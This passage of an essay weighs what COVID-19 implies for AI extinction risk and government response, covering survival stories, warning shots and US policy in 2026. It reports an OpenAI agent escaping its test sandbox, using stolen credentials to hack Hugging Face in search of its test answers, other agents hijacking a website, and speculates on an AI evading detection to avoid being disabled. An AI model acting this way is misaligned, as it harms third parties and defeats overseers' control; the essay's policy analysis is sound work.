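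Even a single historical event can support very different estimates. About half of the large animal species that Freitas-Groff considers went extinct soon after humans arrived, so if humans are the right comparison, the estimate is 50%. But the other great apes are also intelligent and, as far as he knows, caused no extinctions. Averaging over all eight great ape species gives 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He cites Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A large advantage in intelligence may not be enough to dominate another species.

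The estimate from inventions has a similar weakness. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, Freitas-Groff's rule puts the risk from the next one at 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Eighty-one such inventions would give 0.61%, but grouping the same inventions into seven broad categories would give about 6%.

COVID-19 belongs to the class of other proposed extinction threats, which has the lowest average of any class. The average for a more intelligent species is more than a thousand times higher. Arguing from the pandemic to AI therefore relies on the most reassuring comparison in the set. Freitas-Groff's first reason to doubt that comparison is that a virus is not an agent. He gives the species class the most weight and the class containing COVID-19 the second most. That seems sensible for AI acting on its own goals, but diseases and bioweapons are a better comparison for a pandemic caused by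 misuse of AI.

### Survival stories

Cappelen and two fellow philosophers ask how humanity could survive AI. The argument for doom has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the philosophers describe four main ways that could happen.

| Survival story | Main difficulty | What COVID-19 adds |
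|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Progress is fast, and developers have plenty of money and talent | Nothing |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the dangerous research | Every country would have to agree, while each developer gains by continuing | Some evidence about how governments cooperate |
| Alignment: powerful AI has goals that leave humanity alive | Competition for resources and people's efforts to control AI may create conflict | Nothing |
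| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Safeguards would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time | A little, since surveillance often found outbreaks late |

Accidents could lead to a ban, and governments' record after COVID-19 is evidence of whether they would act on such warnings. The pandemic is weaker evidence about oversight. Health workers could stop some outbreaks after missing the first cases, because an undetected case usually infected only a few other people. A powerful AI that escaped detection once might use the time to make sure nobody could disable it.

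None of the four stories involves people surviving a powerful, hostile AI that nobody has stopped. The hopeful reading of COVID-19 would need a fifth, in which the AI attacks and people endure until they can recover. RAND's study is the best attempt to support one. Suppose each of the four stories is a layer of protection with a 50% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 6.25%. A fifth layer that worked half the time would lower this to about 3.1%, and one that worked 90% of the time would lower it to about 0.6%.

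COVID-19 does not justify a figure like 90% for that fifth layer. Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to mean AI capable of threatening humanity's survival, so the fifth layer would face a far more dangerous opponent than any virus. They also consider a period of several thousand years, so one successful defence would not be enough if people kept building such systems.

### Resilience before control is lost

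A broader kind of resilience could help much earlier. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part. They use "resilience" to include much of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call response, such as institutions that keep working through accidents and misuse.

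They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case making the leading companies' models safe would not stop people from misusing others. They also argue that the pace of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, limits how fast AI can transform society. That gives institutions time to adapt, though the three researchers think many need serious reform. The essay announces their new research organisation, which will study these questions.

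This view is closer to the experience of COVID-19 than any story about a hostile superintelligence. Hospitals, food suppliers and governments absorbed the shock and then adjusted. If AI must work through organisations that people control, the same kinds of institution could slow it down or limit the damage. People who expect AI to overwhelm society disagree, largely because they think a very capable AI could get around those organisations. COVID-19 can't settle whether it could, because the virus couldn't deceive officials or pay employees.

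Others had made similar proposals. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends reducing the harm AI does once it is in use, as well as controlling how companies develop it. Its examples include cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. In a RAND publication, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues treat loss of control as an emergency to plan for, and urge governments and developers to build security into AI systems from the start. In another, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson thinks damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life. He argues that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

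Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The foundation announced a $25 billion commitment in October 2025 that also covered medical research, so the amount for resilience may be smaller.

Some preparations, such as stockpiling food and ensuring that staff can run power stations by hand, would give people more time to respond to either a pandemic or an AI attack on infrastructure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. For the same reason, a plan for regaining control of an AI should not depend on networks that the AI could enter.

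Openness is harder to carry over. Chinese scientists could safely publish the virus's genome because the virus could not learn what vaccine designers were doing with it, but a hostile AI could learn from engineers' published plans for disconnecting it. Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't find the faults in a plan they have never seen. The Ebola test that missed Bundibugyo virus shows how long a fault can go unnoticed before an emergency.

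## Using the pandemic to predict how governments will respond to AI risk

Surviving a virus is poor evidence that people could survive a hostile AI, because a virus has no goals. But the pandemic may still help predict whether governments would prevent a hostile AI, if officials respond to warnings about AI the way officials responded to warnings about the coronavirus.

### Krakovna's argument

Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made the pessimistic case in 2020 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from one technology among many to transforming the world. Krakovna used the definition of Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast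 by ordinary standards, since doubling output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

A slow takeoff looks safer than a sudden one because it gives institutions time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered the same opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had dealt with SARS, but its lessons didn't apply well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and most didn't use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as no worse than flu, so anyone who acted early risked looking hysterical.

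Krakovna expected AI risk to be harder to respond to than the pandemic, because its dangers are less tangible than those of a disease. She thought sceptics would seem prudent and people would dismiss each advance as not real AI. She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

In a later comment she added evidence on both sides. Britain put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers didn't want to "cancel Christmas", and both Britain and Canada banned travellers over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. If institutions improve with practice, they might also learn from small AI disasters, at least about how to handle similar ones. She also said the response to COVID-19 had changed her overall estimate of the risk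 from AI only slightly.

### Shah's replies and the objections to them

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised Krakovna's post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that the response to COVID-19 could have been better, but he doubted that it predicted much about AI.

One reason was that governments might have more time to respond to AI. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. For a virus that doubles every three or four days, that is at least 15 doublings, or a more than 30,000-fold increase. A danger that doubled once a year would grow by only 12% in the same two months. Shah expected a slow takeoff to leave several years for the important decisions, so a two-month delay would do little harm. He conceded that AI might never produce the sense of crisis that finally made governments act, and that they might respond to a warning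 without addressing the risk of extinction.

Krakovna thought a better comparison was the years before 2020, when experts were already predicting a pandemic and governments had plenty of time to stock up. Shah may also have overestimated the time available. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano saw about a one in three chance that the current path would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

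Shah also argued that governments had to contain a virus that already existed, whereas the aim with AI is to learn from the failures of weak systems and never deploy a dangerous one. A closer comparison would be what governments had done about diseases nobody had yet identified, judged by what people knew at the time. Shah didn't know enough epidemiology to say how well they had done. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent pandemics by limiting contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that these measures make pandemics rarer but said they can't prevent all of them. Governments' patchy record on both measures since 2020 suggests that they neglect prevention as well as containment, which weakens Shah's reply.

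Learning from weak AI systems works only if they fail in the same ways as powerful ones, which one reader doubted. He gave the example of an AI that learns to value humans and later concludes that only atoms are fundamental. Nobody could be sure what it would value then. He thought that if people can solve only the problems they have already met, disaster is the default. Shah expected that any such problem, if it arose at all, would appear first in systems less general than people.

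He added that much depends on how broadly one describes a failure. In a well-known experiment, an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. If this is described narrowly, as a fault in one game under one training method, fixing it helps with little else. But one can also describe it more broadly as an AI doing something its designers didn't want, and a general solution to that would solve the whole problem.

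Shah's least successful argument was that the pandemic brought many new problems, such as a mask shortage that no country could end by buying from an unaffected neighbour, whereas he expected the basic causes of bad behaviour in AI to stay the same as systems became more powerful. Another reader doubted that an unprecedented technology would bring fewer surprises than a disease, and pointed out that governments had failed at problems they understood well. Shah accepted the second point and said it undercut this argument but not his other two, about time and prevention.

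Finally, Shah considered a strict "outside view", which predicts from a reference class alone. Anyone who uses COVID-19 this way should count the deaths people avoided as well as those they failed to prevent. Humanity reduced the toll to a fraction of what it might have been, so the matching prediction for AI is that people will suffer some bad effects but prevent the worst ones, including extinction. Shah said he did not accept this reasoning himself, but offered it as a reply to people who argue that civilisation failed at COVID-19 and will therefore fail at AI.

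That reply works against a crude pessimist, but the optimistic version is also weak, because halving the number of infections saves many lives, whereas half-controlling an AI that could search for survivors might save nobody. Imperial's projection of 40 million deaths also implies that people only roughly halved the toll. Shah based his own view on a different argument, that people could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe proved impossible. For that reason alone, he would defend a chance of extinction below 80%, and probably below 50%, in a slow takeoff.

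### Whether a pandemic is more like a sudden takeoff

Some readers thought Krakovna had compared the pandemic to the wrong AI scenario. The new coronavirus went from unknown to worldwide within months, which they thought was more like AI suddenly becoming powerful after years of seeming unimportant. In a slow takeoff, they argued, AI would already be doing much of the world's work before it became dangerous, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars.

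Krakovna accepted part of this. She thought the response during 2020 was the best guide to an AI takeoff lasting months, and that the poor preparation before 2020 was the best guide to a slow one. She also doubted that visible effects of AI would lead people to agree about larger dangers. In her example, if every home had a robot, some people would worry more about advanced AI, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

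A slow takeoff could be worse in some ways. One reader expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, as COVID-19 did, which would make it easy for a dangerous AI to find human allies. Another pointed out that developers of safe systems would have only a short lead over developers of unsafe ones, so institutions would have to hold the unsafe systems back for a long time.

### The argument over warning shots

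A warning shot is a harmful event, short of the worst case, that reveals a larger danger and might prompt action. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, argued against relying on one. In early 2021 he had urged people worried about AI to practise on pandemics by getting governments to ban gain-of-function research. He thought this should have been fairly easy, because the pandemic had killed millions, few scientists did such research, and no large industry depended on it. Since governments hadn't managed it, Soares saw little reason to expect them to succeed with AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

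Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?* They expect any survivable disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. AI companies could then say that the remedy is a smarter AI, or one that defends against the weak one. They allow that governments might react strongly if politicians have prepared for it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. They also wrote that gain-of-function research continued "largely unfettered". This is a little too strong, since the United States had by then ordered a halt to federal funding for the dangerous kind.

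Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave the main counterargument in the comments on Soares's post. He argued that governments are large and erratic, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Because COVID-19 is only one example, he suggested, it might still leave perhaps a 10% chance of sensible government action on AI. Other commenters proposed past successes as counterexamples, including the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the destruction of most chemical weapons. One recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who found that it is easy to ban things few people really want, which suggests that banning something as profitable as AI would be hard.

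Another commenter thought governments would take AI more seriously than COVID-19 because they see AI as a national security issue. But a government that sees AI this way may race its rivals, which would make an accident more likely.

Shah and Evan Hubinger, now a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies, whose staff could move to safety work without waiting for a law. They thought Soares was focusing on the wrong audience. Two other commenters quantified their hopes.

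| Step | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People respond usefully | 80% | 17.5% (a good plan, 50%, and enough influence to carry it out, 35%) |
| The response prevents disaster | 70% | 5% |
| All steps | under 5.6% | 0.66% |
| All steps, if a warning shot has already happened | 56% | 0.9% |

The last row shows why the dispute matters more now than it did in 2022. After a clear warning shot, someone who shares Larsen's assumptions should become far more hopeful, while someone who shares Lifland's should hardly change their mind. All these figures were quick guesses. Larsen was also thinking mainly of companies such as OpenAI moving researchers to safety work.

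### Nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19

Other crises can help test whether COVID-19 is typical. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and led to no treaty, although about 140,000 people fled their homes. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 quickly led to two treaties. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, under which countries have phased out 98% of the chemicals responsible. Comparing these cases with COVID-19 suggests five conditions that make an international agreement likely.

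| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable international body already exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the virus's origin is disputed |
| Harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments' interests align | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A solution is ready | Only for American regulators | Yes | Yes | Partly |
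| Result | American reforms | Two treaties | Montreal Protocol | A treaty that countries can't yet sign |

Chernobyl shows how much the first condition can matter. Swedish nuclear workers detected the fallout two days after the explosion, and Moscow admitted the accident only under pressure. But the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts trusted by both sides of the Cold War and staff who could draft treaties. Without the agency, governments would probably have needed years to agree on treaties.

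The ozone agreement took much longer to reach. In 1974, chemists proposed that industrial gases called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. By the time governments negotiated a treaty, the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and supported controls.

Counting all four cases gives a less gloomy forecast than COVID-19 alone. The rule used earlier, which starts by treating every probability as equally likely, puts the chance of an adequate response at one third after one failure and at one half after two successes and two failures. But researchers chose these four cases partly because they are famous, and adding others could easily change the count. The 2011 Fukushima accident, for example, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The conditions are more useful than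 the count, though four cases can't firmly establish them either.

In response to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded an institute whose members inspected one another's plants, and operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl. A warning that achieves little at first can therefore lead to institutions that a later response needs.

### The July 2026 break-in as a warning shot

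On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*, the agent was looking for the answers to its test, for which OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Hugging Face found that the agent had reached a limited set of internal data and credentials, but saw no sign that it had tampered with the company's public models.

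In 2026, supporters of a halt published a framework for judging how useful such an event is as a warning. Its main criteria are whether the event is likely, whether it comes early enough, whether people blame AI for it, and whether they turn against further AI development. Further criteria are whether the event is vivid, sudden and surprising, and whether a policy is ready. The table applies the framework to the break-in and to a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help.

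| Criterion | Pandemic caused with AI's help | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Plausible, and rising as models improve | It happened |
| Timing | May overwhelm governments while AI development continues | Came before any known loss of control that people couldn't reverse |
| Vividness | Very high | Low, since few people noticed any effect on their lives |
| Attribution to AI | Difficult, since investigators might never trace the pathogen to a chatbot | Clear, since OpenAI announced it |
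| Backlash against AI development | Doubtful, since people might want more AI for medicine and defence | Some, though much of it was about one company's safeguards |

A far deadlier event could therefore be the less useful warning. Finding out whether a chatbot had helped make a virus would be even harder than tracing the origin of COVID-19, especially if the culprit had used several accounts or a model on a private computer. The break-in had the opposite problem. Earlier cyberattacks suggest that people remember disruption to daily life more than technical skill. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing systems caused petrol queues across the south-eastern United States and prompted the White House to get involved. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours and made little impression on people outside the security field.

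### How American governments responded

State officials acted first. On 3 August, 13 days after the announcement, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the states also told the company to keep all records of the intrusion. California sued on 16 November. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. California is asking a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

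OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If so, the incident changed a company's behaviour, as Shah and Hubinger had hoped. California claims that OpenAI withheld information, which would be evidence against this, but no court has ruled on the claim.

The quick legal action counts against the strongest form of Soares's pessimism, in which governments hardly respond at all. It is weaker evidence against his main claim, since a lawsuit over past conduct does not stop anyone from building a more dangerous system. States may do more in 2027. On 18 November a report commissioned by California's governor called for powers to shut down AI systems in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors. Hashim and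 colleagues write that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working with legislators on the report's recommendations in January.

Three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee advanced AI, on 23 July, two days after the break-in (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The states took longer to act, but the break-in can't have caused a bill that appeared so quickly. LawAI, a legal research group, says an earlier draft came out of months of negotiation and that Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, was motivated by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks between draft and bill fast for Congress. This fits the lesson of the ozone treaty, that a crisis helps most when people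 have already prepared a solution.

The bill then slowed down. When news emerged that another group of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, the Senate was in recess until 14 September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). When senators returned, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted 11 AI bills that had got through committee and none that had reached the House floor.

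*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious bills that were competing by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | What sets it apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The least prescriptive of the three | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | No Republican sponsor |
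| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, and possible limits on how fast AI capabilities grow | Still a draft, and most measures would start after 18 months |

Krakovna expected people to keep calling the risk overblown until it was too late, yet senators from both parties were demanding action within eight weeks of the announcement. Agreement that AI is dangerous seems to have come sooner than she feared. Action has been slow, which fits both her argument and Soares's. None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. That would be soon enough if governments have Shah's several years, but probably too late if superintelligence arrives in 2027.

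There are also signs of the partisan division that one of Krakovna's readers predicted. The original FRONTIER Act had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, with one Republican backer. Still, the division is much milder than the one over COVID-19 vaccines.

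The White House changed course faster than Congress. On 29 September, two weeks after reports that he opposed regulation, President Trump signed a safety accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, began work in October and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

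The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies set dates for four of its main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December, each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Standards for controlling AI and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

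The accord came only ten weeks after the announcement, from a president who had resisted regulation. This is the best support so far for Kokotajlo's point that a government can do badly on one danger and better on another. But a voluntary promise is much easier to obtain than a binding limit, so the accord hardly tests Soares's prediction. The closest parallel is the institute that American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island. Its inspections worked because operators judged one another's plants in detail. But nobody yet knows how much access the AI auditors will get or what they will do if they find a problem.

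AI companies' interests are also less clear than DuPont's were. DuPont could support a ban because it had something else to sell, but AI companies have no such substitute for more powerful AI. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

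It is also hard to know how much of this resulted from the break-in. Mythos had alarmed some legislators months earlier, Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and by November many people were worried about reports that AI was speeding up AI research. Several small warnings close together may have prompted a response that one alone could not have, much as Uganda learned from repeated outbreaks to keep vaccine doses ready.

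The test is weakest for international agreement, which would eventually be needed to control a danger that any advanced country could create. The break-in had a clear cause but did little harm across borders. No body for AI combines technical expertise with the authority to bring rival governments together, as the atomic energy agency did in 1986. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards investment and national control of the technology. Given the five conditions, the lack of a treaty after July 2026 is unsurprising, so it doesn't show how governments would react to an AI disaster that harmed several countries.
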